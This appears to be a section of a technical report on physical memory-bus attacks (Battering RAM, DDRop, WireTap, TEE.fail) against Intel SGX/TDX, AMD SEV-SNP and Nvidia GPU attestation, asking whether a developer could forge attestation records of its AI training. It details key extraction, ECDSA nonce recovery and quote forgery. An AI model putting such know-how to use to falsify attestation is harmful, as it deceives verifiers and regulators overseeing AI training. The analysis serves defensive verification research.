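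For a forger, however, a stolen key is much more convenient. It works on any computer and can sign any number of reports, including reports about machines that never ran the workload. The AMD attack needs an interposer in the machine named in the report, and the attacker has to repeat the replay for every false launch. The Intel attack lets an attacker read and write enclave memory, so they could either alter a running program or try to steal the keys.

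### Physical access for an intruder and for an owner

KU Leuven says the attack requires limited physical access to the server's motherboard and leaves no trace. SecurityWeek reports that the attacker needs this access only briefly. The researchers have published everything needed to build the interposer, so an attacker does not have to repeat their engineering work.

Although the access can be short, Sakurai points out that both Battering RAM and TEE.fail require somebody to install an interposer directly on the machine. Unlike a BadRAM module, which looks ordinary, the interposer is an extra board, and it has to stay in place for as long as the attacker wants to create aliases. "No trace" fairly describes what the software and the attestation report show, but anyone who looks inside the machine while the board is installed can see it.

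An intruder in somebody else's data centre has to reach the right server, take it out of service long enough to fit the board, and hope that nobody investigates the interruption. The intruder also needs control of the host software later, to place the victim's memory where the aliases can reach it. The Hacker News names a rogue cloud provider or an insider as the likely attacker, and a cloud provider already has physical access to the server and control of its host software.

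An owner that wants a false record faces none of this. It can install the interposer during ordinary maintenance and remove it before an inspection. It can keep other programs away from the addresses that the interposer redirects, because a misdirected write could crash the machine. If an attempt fails, it can restart the server and try again, while an intruder may get only one chance at a machine in use. The owner can also practise for months on an identical machine that nobody is watching.

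At the researchers' price, interposers for a thousand servers would cost about $50,000 in parts. The risk of exposure by its own staff would probably deter an owner more than the cost, because the technicians who install the interposers and the engineers who use them would know about the attack.

### DDR4, DDR5 and TDX

According to Intel, Battering RAM was specific to 3rd-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory. Among AMD's processors, only third-generation EPYC combines SEV-SNP with DDR4, since later generations use DDR5. Intel's original client version of SGX also ran on DDR4 machines but, as Sakurai notes, resisted this class of attack. The Hacker News was therefore too broad in writing that Battering RAM affects all systems with DDR4 memory, particularly those used for confidential computing in public clouds.

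The interposer does not work on DDR5. DDR5 runs faster than DDR4 and sends each address in parts over shared lines, so changing one chosen address bit takes much more precise timing. Keysight concludes that the attack does not apply directly to DDR5 or to TDX, while SecurityWeek reports that a more advanced interposer might work on DDR5. The obstacle is therefore an engineering one, and DDR5 servers still use deterministic encryption, which Sakurai treats as the root cause that Battering RAM shares with TEE.fail.

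TDX's stronger mode had a second defence because it stores an authentication code with each line of memory. The Battering RAM paper argues that simple aliasing can replay old data but not the matching authentication code. Replaying both would require an interposer that could capture and replay all the bus traffic, which the paper describes as possible in theory but much harder to build.

In late 2025, a verifier could counter Battering RAM fairly simply by refusing reports from the older processors. The certificates behind an AMD report show which processor family signed it, so the verifier did not have to rely on the owner's word. Intel and AMD had both been selling DDR5 servers for years, so a developer could hardly object that newer machines were unavailable.

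### DDRop and the move to newer servers

That answer held for about a year, until on 14 September 2026 The Hacker News (2026) reported an attack called DDRop that works against Intel TDX, scalable SGX and AMD SEV-SNP. DDRop uses an active interposer that costs less than $200 to build. TDX servers use DDR5, so a cheap active interposer can now operate on DDR5 memory.

Instead of creating aliases, DDRop's interposer silently drops the write when the processor sends new data to memory, so the module keeps the old ciphertext. The next time the processor fetches that line from memory, it decrypts the old data and treats it as current. The decryption succeeds because the address and the key have not changed. This is a form of replay that doesn't require the attacker to copy anything.

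Dropping writes is less flexible than aliasing. With an alias, an attacker can save several versions of a line and restore any of them later, or move ciphertext between two enclaves. Dropping a write can only preserve the version already in the cell, so the attacker has to act at the moment the data changes.

But dropping writes avoids the difficulty that Battering RAM reports in TDX. If the interposer drops the whole write, the module keeps the old data and the old authentication code. The two still match, so a check that compares them should pass.

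Other work in 2026 did not extend runtime aliasing to DDR5. Jo Van Bulck, one of the four researchers behind Battering RAM, summarised the group's attacks in a May talk at Graz University of Technology, and the talk's abstract mentioned no DDR5 version. *Past the Perimeter* (Van Bulck, 2026) presented runtime aliasing as evidence of fundamental limits in current designs that protect large amounts of memory. The University of Birmingham survey of consumer modules for the *Download More RAM* attack covered both DDR4 and DDR5. However, that attack creates aliases by rewriting configuration chips, and these aliases exist from boot onwards, so they are the kind that Intel's and AMD's server checks can detect.

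DDRop requires an attacker who already controls the server's software and can briefly access the hardware. In a cloud, that attacker would most likely be the provider or a well-placed insider. A developer that owns its training servers already has both kinds of access. A regulator that had decided to accept only TDX reports after the 2025 attacks would have to account for stale data on TDX machines too.

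## WireTap: recovering an SGX attestation key from encrypted memory traffic

A passive interposer can only record memory traffic, so the attacker has to find something useful in the recording. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019), Lee, Jung and colleagues gave what they believed was the first practical demonstration that an attacker could learn an SGX program's secrets by listening to the bus. They called the attack Membuster and presented it at USENIX Security 2020.

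Lee and colleagues used a desktop with client SGX, whose ciphertext changes on every write, so they could learn nothing from the encrypted data. But the processor sends memory addresses unencrypted, and the addresses a program accesses can reveal what it is working on. The spell checker Hunspell, for example, keeps its dictionary in memory and accesses a different location for each word. By following the addresses, they could recover most of a confidential document from a single run. They used the same method to recover words from emails that a mail server was indexing in a Memcached database.

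Membuster is also the source of the $170,000 estimate for tapping a memory bus. It was the purchase price of the most capable of three analysers that Lee and colleagues surveyed. Vendors rented out the other two for $6,500 and $8,000 a month. The equipment was expensive partly because it had to keep up with the bus. Lee and colleagues calculated that the address lines of a common DDR4 module produce about 4.5 GiB of data per second, and the data lines four times as much. Chuang and colleagues call the $170,000 figure "vastly overestimated". It does overstate the minimum cost, but Lee and colleagues never presented it as a minimum, and they thought the cost manageable for a strongly motivated attacker.

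In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted a signing key from an SGX server with an attack they called WireTap. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, they built the interposer from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000 and slowed down the DDR4 traffic to collect it. WireTap revealed more than Membuster had because Intel had since moved SGX on servers to deterministic encryption, so an attacker could now learn from the data lines, which had been useless to Lee and colleagues.

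### Building a dictionary of ciphertexts

Deterministic encryption lets an attacker recognise a repeated value, but to read the value, the attacker needs a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to plaintexts. Keysight explains that the WireTap team built its dictionary by writing known values to memory and recording the ciphertext each one produced on the bus.

Scalable SGX makes this easier because it encrypts the memory of all enclaves with one key. If the attacker's own enclave writes 7 at some address, the ciphertext is the same as if Intel's quoting enclave had written 7 there. The attacker can therefore prepare the dictionary in an enclave that contains no secrets.

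A dictionary is only practical for data with few possible values, since a 16-byte block can hold 2^128 different values, far too many to record. Intel accordingly describes WireTap as an attack on "low entropy" data. A signing key is a random number of about 256 bits, which is too large for a dictionary, but it is vulnerable because the processor calculates with such numbers in small pieces.

### A signature computed four bits at a time

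SGX attestation keys are used with ECDSA, a signature scheme based on points on an elliptic curve. Two points on the curve can be added to give a third. G is a fixed, public point, and kG is the sum of k copies of G. Computing kG from k is quick, but there is no known practical way to recover k from kG on an ordinary computer. The signer's private key is a secret number d, and the public key is the point dG.

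For each signature, the signer picks a new secret random number k, called the nonce, and computes kG. Adding G to itself repeatedly would take longer than the age of the universe, so programs use a table. A program might first compute sixteen entries, 0G to 15G. It then splits k into groups of four bits and, for each group, multiplies a running total by 16 and adds the matching entry.

With a nonce of only 12 bits, say 935, the groups are 0011, 1010 and 0111, or 3, 10 and 7. The program starts with 3G and multiplies by 16 to get 48G. It adds 10G to get 58G, multiplies by 16 again to get 928G, and adds 7G to reach 935G.

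Now suppose that the program copies each chosen entry to the same working location before adding it. Only sixteen values can ever appear there, and all of them are public, because anyone can calculate 0G to 15G. The attacker prepares a dictionary of sixteen ciphertexts for that location and watches the program sign. The ciphertexts in this table are invented:

| Lookup | Ciphertext on the bus | Dictionary entry | Bits of the nonce |
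|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9c41… | 3G | 0011 |
| 2 | 52b8… | 10G | 1010 |
| 3 | d07e… | 7G | 0111 |

The values in the last column together form the nonce. Recovering a real 256-bit nonce takes 64 lookups, each of which reveals four bits. Chuang and colleagues illustrate the same kind of table lookup in their summary of TEE.fail, the DDR5 attack that grew out of WireTap.

The attacker has to build the dictionary for the working location, because the same entry encrypts to a different ciphertext at its address in the table. Even without a dictionary, the attacker could still see from the bus traffic which of the 64 lookups used the same entry. There are about 21 trillion ways to match sixteen ciphertexts to sixteen entries, few enough for a large computer to try, whereas a 256-bit nonce has about 10^77 possible values.

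### Why one nonce gives away the private key

An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The first comes from the horizontal coordinate of the point kG. The second is

s = k⁻¹(z + r·d) mod n

where z is a hash of the message and n is a fixed public number, the number of points that the multiples of G run through before they repeat. All arithmetic is modulo n, and k⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k.

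Anyone who has the signed message knows r, s, z and n. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, k and d, and a second signature doesn't help because it brings a new nonce with it. But if the attacker knows k, multiplying both sides by k gives

s·k = z + r·d mod n

and solving for d gives

d = r⁻¹(s·k − z) mod n.

A small example has n = 23, d = 7, k = 10 and z = 4, and assumes that the curve gives r = 3. The inverse of 10 modulo 23 is 7, because 10 × 7 = 70 = 3 × 23 + 1. The signer computes s = 7 × (4 + 3 × 7) = 175, which is 14 modulo 23. An attacker who has learned that k = 10 calculates 14 × 10 − 4 = 136, which is 21 modulo 23. The inverse of 3 is 8, so the attacker recovers the private key d by calculating 21 × 8 = 168, which is 7 modulo 23.

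One signature is therefore enough to recover the private key d if the attacker sees all of the signature's lookups. The attacker can check d by multiplying it by G, which must give the public key. If two of the 64 lookups are missing, only 256 candidates remain, and a computer can test them all almost instantly.

SecurityWeek lists encrypting the signature inside the quote among the researchers' suggested countermeasures. This would help because an attacker who knows k still cannot solve for d without s. However, only a trusted party could be able to decrypt the signature. If whoever requested the quote could choose the recipient, the attacker could request one and name themselves.

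### Why constant-time code does not help

Table lookups have long been known to leak secrets in cryptographic software. A simple program would fetch 3G from one address and 10G from another, so anyone watching addresses, as Lee and colleagues did, could recover the nonce. The standard defence is constant-time code, in which neither the addresses nor the branches depend on a secret. A constant-time lookup reads all sixteen entries every time and uses arithmetic to keep the one it needs.

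This makes the addresses the same for every nonce, but the value the program keeps still differs. Once that value reaches memory, deterministic encryption gives it a recognisable ciphertext.

*Cipherfix* (Wichelmann, Pätschke and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with an even simpler operation. Cryptographic code often has to swap two variables only if a secret bit is 1. The constant-time version writes to both variables in either case, so the addresses reveal nothing. But the ciphertext changes if the bit is 1 and the two values differ, and stays the same if the bit is 0, because the program writes back the old values. The attacker can learn the bit without a dictionary by comparing the ciphertext before and after.

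Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *CipherGuard*, list constant-time signature code from OpenSSL, WolfSSL, MbedTLS and OpenSSH as having this weakness. They add that careful programming may not be enough, because the compiler moves values to memory when it runs short of registers. Their work assumes a hypervisor that reads the ciphertext through software, but they note that tapping the memory bus extends the attack to any TEE with deterministic encryption.

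Software can resist the attack by masking each secret with a fresh random value on every write, much as Intel suggests. The masks have to be large, since Wichelmann and colleagues calculate that an 8-bit mask can be expected to repeat after about 16 writes. Masking also slows programs down. Jiang and colleagues report that programs protected with the fastest version of Cipherfix ran on average 2.4 to 16.8 times slower, and that their own method reduced this to between 1.76 and 3.10 times. That would be a serious drawback for training a model, but would matter much less for an enclave that only signs an occasional quote. Secret Network, one of the blockchain projects that the WireTap team attacked, says it is looking at ways to harden Intel's two signing enclaves, a task it describes as complex and high-risk.

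### Why control of the operating system matters

An interposer alone would miss most of this, because a value that stays in the processor's caches never crosses the bus. If a program wrote the results of all 64 lookups to the same location in quick succession, each would overwrite the previous one in the cache, and only the last might reach memory.

Lee and colleagues had the same difficulty. They used administrator rights to install a modified SGX driver that made the victim's data compete for a small part of the cache, so it went out to memory more often. SecurityWeek reports that the WireTap team took control of the enclave by flushing the cache, which forces the cached data onto the bus.

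The attacker also has to know which step of the calculation each ciphertext belongs to. Wichelmann and colleagues assume an attacker who can interrupt the protected program, reconstruct its path through the code, and match each step with a snapshot of the encrypted memory. In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues could observe only one of the server's many memory channels, so they also changed the operating system's kernel to put the data they wanted on that channel.

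SGX allows an operating system to do all of this, because Intel left the operating system in charge of memory and scheduling. The server's owner already has the administrator rights that the attack requires. The owner can also request as many signatures from the quoting enclave as needed, and so can try again if a recording fails.

### An attestation key from a machine in trusted status

The WireTap team extracted the quoting enclave's attestation key from a server with a third-generation Xeon processor. SecurityWeek reports that the extraction took no more than 45 minutes with the interposer in place. That time excludes the months of work that go into first building such an attack, though an attacker who follows published research has much less of that work to do.

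The WireTap paper describes the server as in "fully trusted status", so a verifier could not have avoided the problem by rejecting machines with outdated firmware. Intel acknowledged the attack but considered it out of scope, like other physical attacks.

Each SGX server has its own attestation key, so stealing one does not reveal any other. Keysight still calls WireTap a "break once, run everywhere" attack, arguing that a verifier cannot tell whether a stolen key produced a given quote. That description is accurate if the verifier accepts quotes from any genuine Intel server, because an attacker with one stolen key can then deceive it about any number of machines. If the verifier accepts only quotes from a list of known servers, a stolen key is useless unless it came from a server on the list. Such a list gives little protection against a developer that attests its own training, because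 the developer owns every server on it.

### Forged quotes on four blockchain networks

The team tested what an attacker could do with a stolen key against blockchain projects that rely on SGX. Secret Network lists itself, Phala, Crust and IntegriTEE as the targets and says the researchers extracted sensitive data, but it gives no details for IntegriTEE.

Secret and Phala run smart contracts, programs that a blockchain's participants execute jointly, and use SGX to keep the contracts' data private from the people who run the machines. In Secret's design, according to sgx.fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, every validator (a machine that helps run the network) keeps the same private key in its enclave, and users encrypt their messages with the matching public key. A new machine must prove by attestation that it is running the genuine enclave before it can receive the private key.

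With a stolen attestation key, the researchers could sign a quote that described the genuine enclave while they ran their own software. SecurityWeek reports that they used a custom quoting enclave to do this against both Phala and Secret, obtained the keys that encrypt contract data, and could decrypt that data across the network. Because the key is shared, admitting one fake enclave can expose all users' data even if every honest validator's hardware works perfectly.

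Both projects said their users had not been harmed. Secret Network said that the forged enclave had joined only its test network, and that the researchers had given assurances that they took nothing from the live one. It added that the attack could threaten privacy but not funds. Phala (2025) said that its master key was held by a restricted group of machines called gatekeepers, and that no new gatekeeper had joined since the network was deployed. If so, an outsider with a forged quote could not have used it on the live network. In that case, Phala's control over who could join protected the network. Attestation was supposed to make that control unnecessary, but it had failed.

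Phala also said it would replace SGX with Intel TDX and Nvidia's confidential computing, and described TDX as hardened against physical attacks on the bus. Four weeks later, TEE.fail undermined TDX attestation as well.

The attack on Crust, a storage network, had a different aim. Crust's participants store files and use an enclave to prove that they still have them. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker with a stolen key and a modified enclave could fake these proofs. The operator of a Crust machine could then use a forged quote to claim work it had not done, without needing to steal anyone's data. A developer with a self-attested training record would be in much the same position.

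### When the stolen secret is a signing key

WireTap only reads memory, and every signature that the quoting enclave itself produces is genuine. With most secrets, such as a customer's records, the harm would end with the disclosure. But anyone who reads a signing key can use it to sign anything. Once the machine's owner has the key, a correct signature no longer shows that an enclave produced the quote.

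Better integrity protection would not prevent this kind of theft. An authentication code can detect altered memory, but WireTap alters nothing. Keysight concludes that "encryption without integrity is not protection", and reports Intel's statement that the integrity mode available with TDX mitigates the underlying flaw. That conclusion fits Battering RAM, which alters what the processor reads. To stop an attacker who only observes memory traffic, the ciphertext has to change each time the program writes the same value.

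## TEE.fail: attacks on Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory

Server processors with DDR5 memory use the same deterministic encryption as the DDR4 machine in the WireTap experiment. On 28 October 2025, four weeks after WireTap, the Georgia Tech and Purdue University team (Chuang and colleagues) published TEE.fail, which extends the attack to these processors. They believe it is the first ciphertext attack on DDR5 systems. Asad and colleagues list the full paper under the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

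TDX runs only on processors that use DDR5, so WireTap could not attack it. TEE.fail tested a 5th-generation Xeon and an EPYC processor with AMD's Zen 5 design. Intel's list of affected processors also includes the 4th-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6, so it covers every TDX processor then on sale. AMD's previous design, Zen 4, also combines SEV-SNP with DDR5 and deterministic encryption, and it lacks Ciphertext Hiding, a feature AMD introduced in Zen 5 against attacks of this kind.

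A verifier could respond to the DDR4 attacks by refusing reports from older processors, but after TEE.fail there was no newer generation it could require instead. According to the trade publication CyberInsider, the researchers had notified Intel, AMD and Nvidia between April and August.

### Recording traffic on a DDR5 module

Each DDR5 module has two independent channels where a DDR4 module has one, and CyberInsider reports that this made the probe simpler, even though a faster bus should be harder to tap. A DDR4 module moves a 64-byte cache line over 64 data lines in eight steps, while a DDR5 module moves it over 32 lines in sixteen steps. An attacker who taps one DDR5 channel therefore gets complete cache lines from half as many data lines.

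A passive interposer only has to record signals accurately, so it also avoids the difficulty that kept Battering RAM from working on DDR5, which was changing an address bit at exactly the right moment. Chuang and colleagues recorded the signals with outdated logic analysers (instruments that record digital signals), which were cheap because of their age and had not been designed for this use. The setup cost less than $1,000.

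The attacker sees only a small part of memory. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for TDX or SGX to start, which makes sixteen DDR5 channels, and the researchers could record only one. If the processor spread data evenly, fifteen of every sixteen cache lines would travel on unrecorded channels. The researchers had to work out how the processor assigns physical addresses to modules before they could use the kernel to steer the data they wanted onto the recorded channel.

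The team built two versions of the equipment. Goodin (2025) reports in the Ars Technica article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that one fits into a 17-inch briefcase, so somebody could smuggle it into a data centre. The other is larger and suits people attacking servers they operate themselves.

Reports differ on how long the attack takes. Goodin calls it a three-minute attack, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives about 15 minutes. Neither source specifies which steps its figure includes, and Chuang and colleagues give no duration in their poster. The difference could determine whether an intruder gets caught, but it hardly matters to an owner, who can leave the equipment connected for days.

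### The provisioning certification key

TEE.fail extracted the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which is one step above the attestation key extracted in WireTap in Intel's signing chain and is the most damaging secret an Intel server can leak. For both SGX and TDX, the PCK's signature is the verifier's only evidence that an attestation key came from a genuine quoting enclave. Replacing the attestation key does not stop an attacker who has the PCK, because the attacker can certify another one.

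The extraction used the dictionary method from WireTap. Chuang and colleagues say they could extract an Intel attestation key from a single quote-signing operation. The PCK also produces ECDSA signatures, so it is vulnerable in the same way.

The machine's attestation status was UpToDate, the best rating Intel gives. A verifier determines the rating by comparing the versions of the machine's firmware and security components with Intel's list of current ones. The machine did have the current versions, so the rating was accurate, but it doesn't show what somebody has plugged into the memory slots.

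According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel told them that it could not change the memory encryption engine of existing processors through a microcode update (a change to the processor's internal instructions). Verifiers therefore cannot use version numbers to tell a vulnerable machine from a safe one. With firmware flaws, by contrast, Intel can usually release a repair with new version numbers and have verifiers downgrade any machine without it.

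### A TDX quote with impossible measurements

The researchers used the stolen key to forge a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the quote passed verification with the status UpToDate.

A launch measurement in TDX is a SHA-384 hash, which looks like 96 random hexadecimal digits. Nobody knows a practical way to write software whose hash matches a value picked in advance. The measurement in the forged quote was plainly made up, so the TDX hardware cannot have obtained it by measuring a virtual machine. The quote's valid signature therefore proved that a quote could be signed without any software having been loaded.

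A careful verifier would still have rejected this quote because its measurement didn't match the expected value. But the expected value is usually not secret. Anyone with a copy of the approved software can calculate it, and a forger can put it in a quote as easily as a meaningless value, which would make the forged quote indistinguishable from a genuine one.

This forgery works even if nobody has ever run the approved image, unlike the replay attacks on AMD machines. Goodin adds that the interposer can be disconnected after the theft, and that a computer with another manufacturer's processor can then pass as one protected by Intel's TEEs.

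The forger also fills in the rest of the quote, including the four registers where TDX records software loaded after launch and any random number the verifier sends to check that the quote is fresh.

Every quote comes with a PCK certificate that identifies one platform. Intel signs this certificate, so the forger cannot alter it. All quotes forged with one stolen PCK would therefore appear to come from the same server. A verifier that expected reports from a thousand servers could notice this, so a developer that wanted to forge reports for the whole cluster would have to extract a PCK from each machine.

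### Revoking a key that the thief has published

The researchers also built a bot that signed fake quotes with a genuine SGX attestation key. Intel responded in November 2025 by updating its revocation lists, which identify certificates that verifiers should no longer accept. A verifier that refreshed its list after the afternoon of 9 November should reject the bot's quotes. The sample verification tool the researchers distributed with the bot contains an older copy of the list and still accepts them.

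A revocation takes effect only when verifiers fetch the new list, which is easy enough to arrange. It is harder to find out that somebody has stolen a key. Intel knew about this theft because the researchers had announced it. Intel asks anyone who suspects misuse of an attestation key to report it, but a single forged quote gives no grounds for suspicion. A developer that had extracted keys from its own servers would have good reason not to report it.

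### BuilderNet and the forged Azure data

The team tried the stolen keys on services that real users depend on. According to Goodin, it used separate infrastructure identical to the services' own for ethical reasons.

One target was BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. Whoever assembles a block sees pending trades before they take effect and can profit by inserting their own trade ahead of them, which is called frontrunning. BuilderNet has several operators run its software in TDX virtual machines so that none of them can read users' transactions or tamper with their order. Chuang and colleagues write that BuilderNet processes millions of dollars each month.

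TEE.fail showed that a malicious operator with a stolen attestation key could join BuilderNet, obtain the network's configuration secrets and decrypt confidential transactions. The operator could also access the wallet from which BuilderNet pays Ethereum's validators. It could frontrun users while attesting that it was running the approved software, then cite that attestation in its defense if anyone complained.

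BuilderNet's machines run in clouds such as Microsoft's Azure, where a TDX quote is only part of the evidence. On Azure, Intel's launch measurement covers a layer of Microsoft software beneath the customer's operating system. That layer simulates a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records which software a computer has started, and the simulated TPM records what the customer loads. A forger therefore also has to supply false TPM data. Flashbots, the company behind BuilderNet, confirms that the TEE.fail paper discusses forging this data.

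The TPM data adds little if the verifier trusts the TPM's key only because a TDX quote attests to it, since someone who can forge the quote can make it attest to a different key. Microsoft also issues certificates for these TPM keys. A stolen Intel key cannot be used to sign them, so a verifier that requires a Microsoft certificate has a check that does not depend on Intel's chain.

Flashbots rejects the conclusion that BuilderNet is vulnerable. It says that the researchers attacked a non-production instance in a lab, that the live network accepts only operators in approved cloud environments, and that forged TPM quotes would not be enough because BuilderNet also checks the operator's IP address against a list. These claims are compatible with the researchers' finding that TDX attestation would not keep out a dishonest operator with its own server. Flashbots relies on other controls to exclude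 such operators. It also says it wants to open BuilderNet to more participants later and plans to have them prove that their machines are in approved data centres.

### A correct check of a false quote

The researchers also submitted a forged quote to Automata's verifier on a test network, and the verifier accepted it. Automata provides programs that verify Intel quotes on a blockchain. Other projects can call these programs instead of writing their own, and because the programs run publicly, anyone can confirm that the verification took place and followed the rules. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* counts deployments on 11 live blockchains.

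The program had no bug, and the signatures and certificates it checked were valid. Other verifiers, however many, would have reached the same result from the same evidence. According to the essay, the TEE.fail paper names ElizaOS, Espresso and Puffer's UniFi as projects that lose their guarantees because they rely on Automata. The essay adds that several of Automata's users have further admission controls, so a forged quote would not necessarily get an attacker into their systems.

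The team also forged TDX attestations for applications built with dstack, Phala's toolkit for confidential virtual machines, and combined them with a GPU attestation from a different computer.

### Taking Secret Network's master key without a forgery

In the attack on Secret Network, the researchers read a key directly out of a Secret enclave on a machine they controlled. They did not need an attestation key or a forged quote like the one used in the WireTap experiment.

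Chuang and colleagues extracted the enclave's private key for elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman. In this method, two parties each combine their own private key with the other's public key to arrive at the same secret, which they can use to encrypt what they send each other. With the extracted key, the researchers obtained Secret Network's master key, called the consensus seed. The network's tokens had a total market value of $57 million at the time.

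This matters for Secret Network, which had responded to WireTap by closing the network to new machines and drawing up a list of trusted ones. Goodin writes that this eliminated the possibility of the attack. It does keep out a stranger with a forged quote, but an operator already on the list has a genuine enclave with the seed inside it and could tap its own server without forging anything. The list helps against that operator only if the network has good reason to trust the operator, or if the machine is somewhere the operator cannot open it.

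Secret Labs, which develops the network, called TEE.fail an extension of WireTap to more processors and said that neither data nor funds were at risk, citing its earlier countermeasures. It said that it runs the servers for its separate cloud products itself, in certified data centres where it considers physical access effectively impossible.

### Ciphertext Hiding on AMD's Zen 5

AMD's attestation key, the VCEK, stays inside the Secure Processor on the die, so a recording of the memory bus does not contain it. On AMD hardware, TEE.fail instead targets a key of the kind a customer's own software would use.

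Ciphertext attacks on AMD machines predate TEE.fail. *CipherLeaks*, presented at USENIX Security in 2021, showed that a malicious hypervisor could recover keys from constant-time cryptographic code by reading a virtual machine's ciphertext and watching how it changed. In 2022, AMD published guidance on how programmers could limit the leak. On Zen 5, it offered Ciphertext Hiding, a more thorough remedy that prevents the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext.

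Ciphertext Hiding does not stop an interposer from recording the ciphertext on the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL's constant-time ECDSA code running in a confidential virtual machine on a Zen 5 server that supports the feature.

On a Zen 4 server, a dishonest owner would not need an interposer to collect the ciphertext, because the hypervisor can read it. Ciphertext Hiding is therefore still useful in a cloud, where it forces an attacker who has taken over the host software to gain physical access to the server as well, but an owner that attests its own machines already has that access.

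The team did not extract the VCEK or forge a SEV-SNP report. Goodin's article obscures this difference by stating that both Intel's and AMD's TEEs can no longer be trusted after the attack. AMD's bulletin more precisely describes a loss of confidentiality for encrypted data at runtime. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* makes the same distinction, crediting TEE.fail with extracting the full PCK on Intel and reopening the ciphertext side channel on AMD. That paper's own software-only attack on the VCEK's seed first ran code on the Secure Processor, then exploited weak access control in the circuit that reads the chip's fused secrets.

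| Key | Where it is in use | Result with TEE.fail | What a holder can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel PCK | Intel's provisioning enclave, in main memory | Extracted | Certify attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX quote |
| Secret Network node's private key | The project's own SGX enclave, in main memory | Extracted | Obtain the network's master key |
| OpenSSL signing key | AMD confidential virtual machine, in main memory | Extracted on Zen 5 | Sign anything in that virtual machine's name |
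| AMD VCEK | Secure Processor, on the die | Not extracted | Sign any SEV-SNP report for that chip |

Meta, which uses SEV-SNP for AI features in WhatsApp, told Goodin that its implementation has protections that would stop a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its servers. It did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from the AMD TEE. That alone is serious for a messaging service, but the consequences for a training record depend on what the extracted secret was used for.

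### Keys that sign results inside the virtual machine

An attestation report describes a virtual machine at one moment, so software that produces a long series of results usually signs them with its own key. The verifier then relies on a chain in which the VCEK signs the report, the report identifies the software's key, and that key signs the results.

The OpenSSL experiment exposed a program's signing key but left the attestation process intact. Suppose a training program signs a log entry each time it saves a copy of the model. If the server's owner recovers the program's key from the memory bus, the owner can sign log entries that the program never wrote. Every field of the attestation report, including the launch measurement, remains genuine because the approved software did start on a real AMD processor and generate the key. The verifier therefore cannot tell from the report that the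 key has since leaked.

The danger also applies to Intel machines, but an owner who has the PCK can forge the report as well, and so has less need of the program's key. On AMD, the program's key is the weak point that a passive interposer can reach.

A program could reduce its dependence on such a key by requesting a new attestation report for each important result, with the result's hash in the report's free 64 bytes. The processor would sign each report on the die with the VCEK, so an attacker could not use a stolen OpenSSL key to sign false results. An active interposer might still change the data before the program computed the hash. On Intel machines, this defense would not work against TEE.fail, because the key that signs the reports is in main memory.

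### Requirements of the attack and later work

TEE.fail requires physical access to the server and control of its privileged software, both of which are hard to get in a well-run cloud. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, and argues that a hardware attack there would involve a chain of people who knew about it. The essay attributes this security to the building and its staff, but a TDX quote does not show whether it came from a rented server or one in an attacker's garage.

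None of the vendors' notices or the projects' replies mentions an attack outside the researchers' tests. This is weaker evidence that none has occurred than it would be for most kinds of break-in, because a verifier who accepts a forged attestation report, unlike the owner of an emptied wallet, has no sign that anything is wrong.

Affected machines will remain exposed for as long as they are in use. Chuang and colleagues expect bus interposition to remain viable for the foreseeable future. Sakurai wrote in September 2026 that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic.

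As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of the DDR5 key extraction. The closest extension is DDRop, the active attack reported that September, which suppresses writes to DDR5 memory. It complements TEE.fail especially on AMD machines, where a stale value in memory could affect what the VCEK signs.

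## Nvidia GPU attestation on a compromised host

Most of the computation in a large training run happens on GPUs, so a verifier needs evidence about them as well as the CPU that controls them. Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but has published few details of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of the design by intercepting communication between Nvidia's software and an H100 in a server with AMD CPUs.

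A confidential GPU needs a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor to set it up and send it work. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential virtual machines, calls the CPU the trust anchor for attestation in this arrangement. TEE.fail therefore undermined evidence about GPUs too when it extracted Intel's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), even though it did not attack a GPU.

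### How the virtual machine checks the GPU

Nvidia burns a unique Device Identity Key into each GPU during manufacture and issues a certificate for it. At start-up, the GPU derives an attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware. The identity key certifies the attestation key, which the GPU uses to sign its report. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, and lists the driver and firmware versions.

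A checking program inside the confidential virtual machine requests the report. It verifies the certificate chain up to Nvidia's root, uses an Nvidia service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, and compares the hashes with the reference values Nvidia publishes for those versions. If every check passes, the user can let the GPU start work.

The virtual machine and the GPU also set up an encrypted channel. Nvidia's driver and a small processor on the GPU agree on a master secret and derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. The GPU in this design cannot access the virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange data through a shared area that the host can read. The sender encrypts data before putting it there. The encryption uses a counter that increases with each message, so a replayed message fails the receiver's integrity check. Server memory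 has no such protection. Nvidia's threat model covers an attacker who monitors or alters traffic between the CPU and the GPU, whereas Intel and AMD exclude such attacks on the memory bus from theirs.

Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves the queue information around them readable. A malicious host could change the pointers that mark the next command, so that the GPU receives commands out of order, receives some twice or misses some. The researchers consider this a partial threat to integrity and reported it to Nvidia.

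The encrypted channel also protects data only after the virtual machine has encrypted it. Before that, the host's DRAM holds the data and the virtual machine's copies of the channel keys under deterministic encryption, and an interposer might reach them there.

### A genuine report from a different computer

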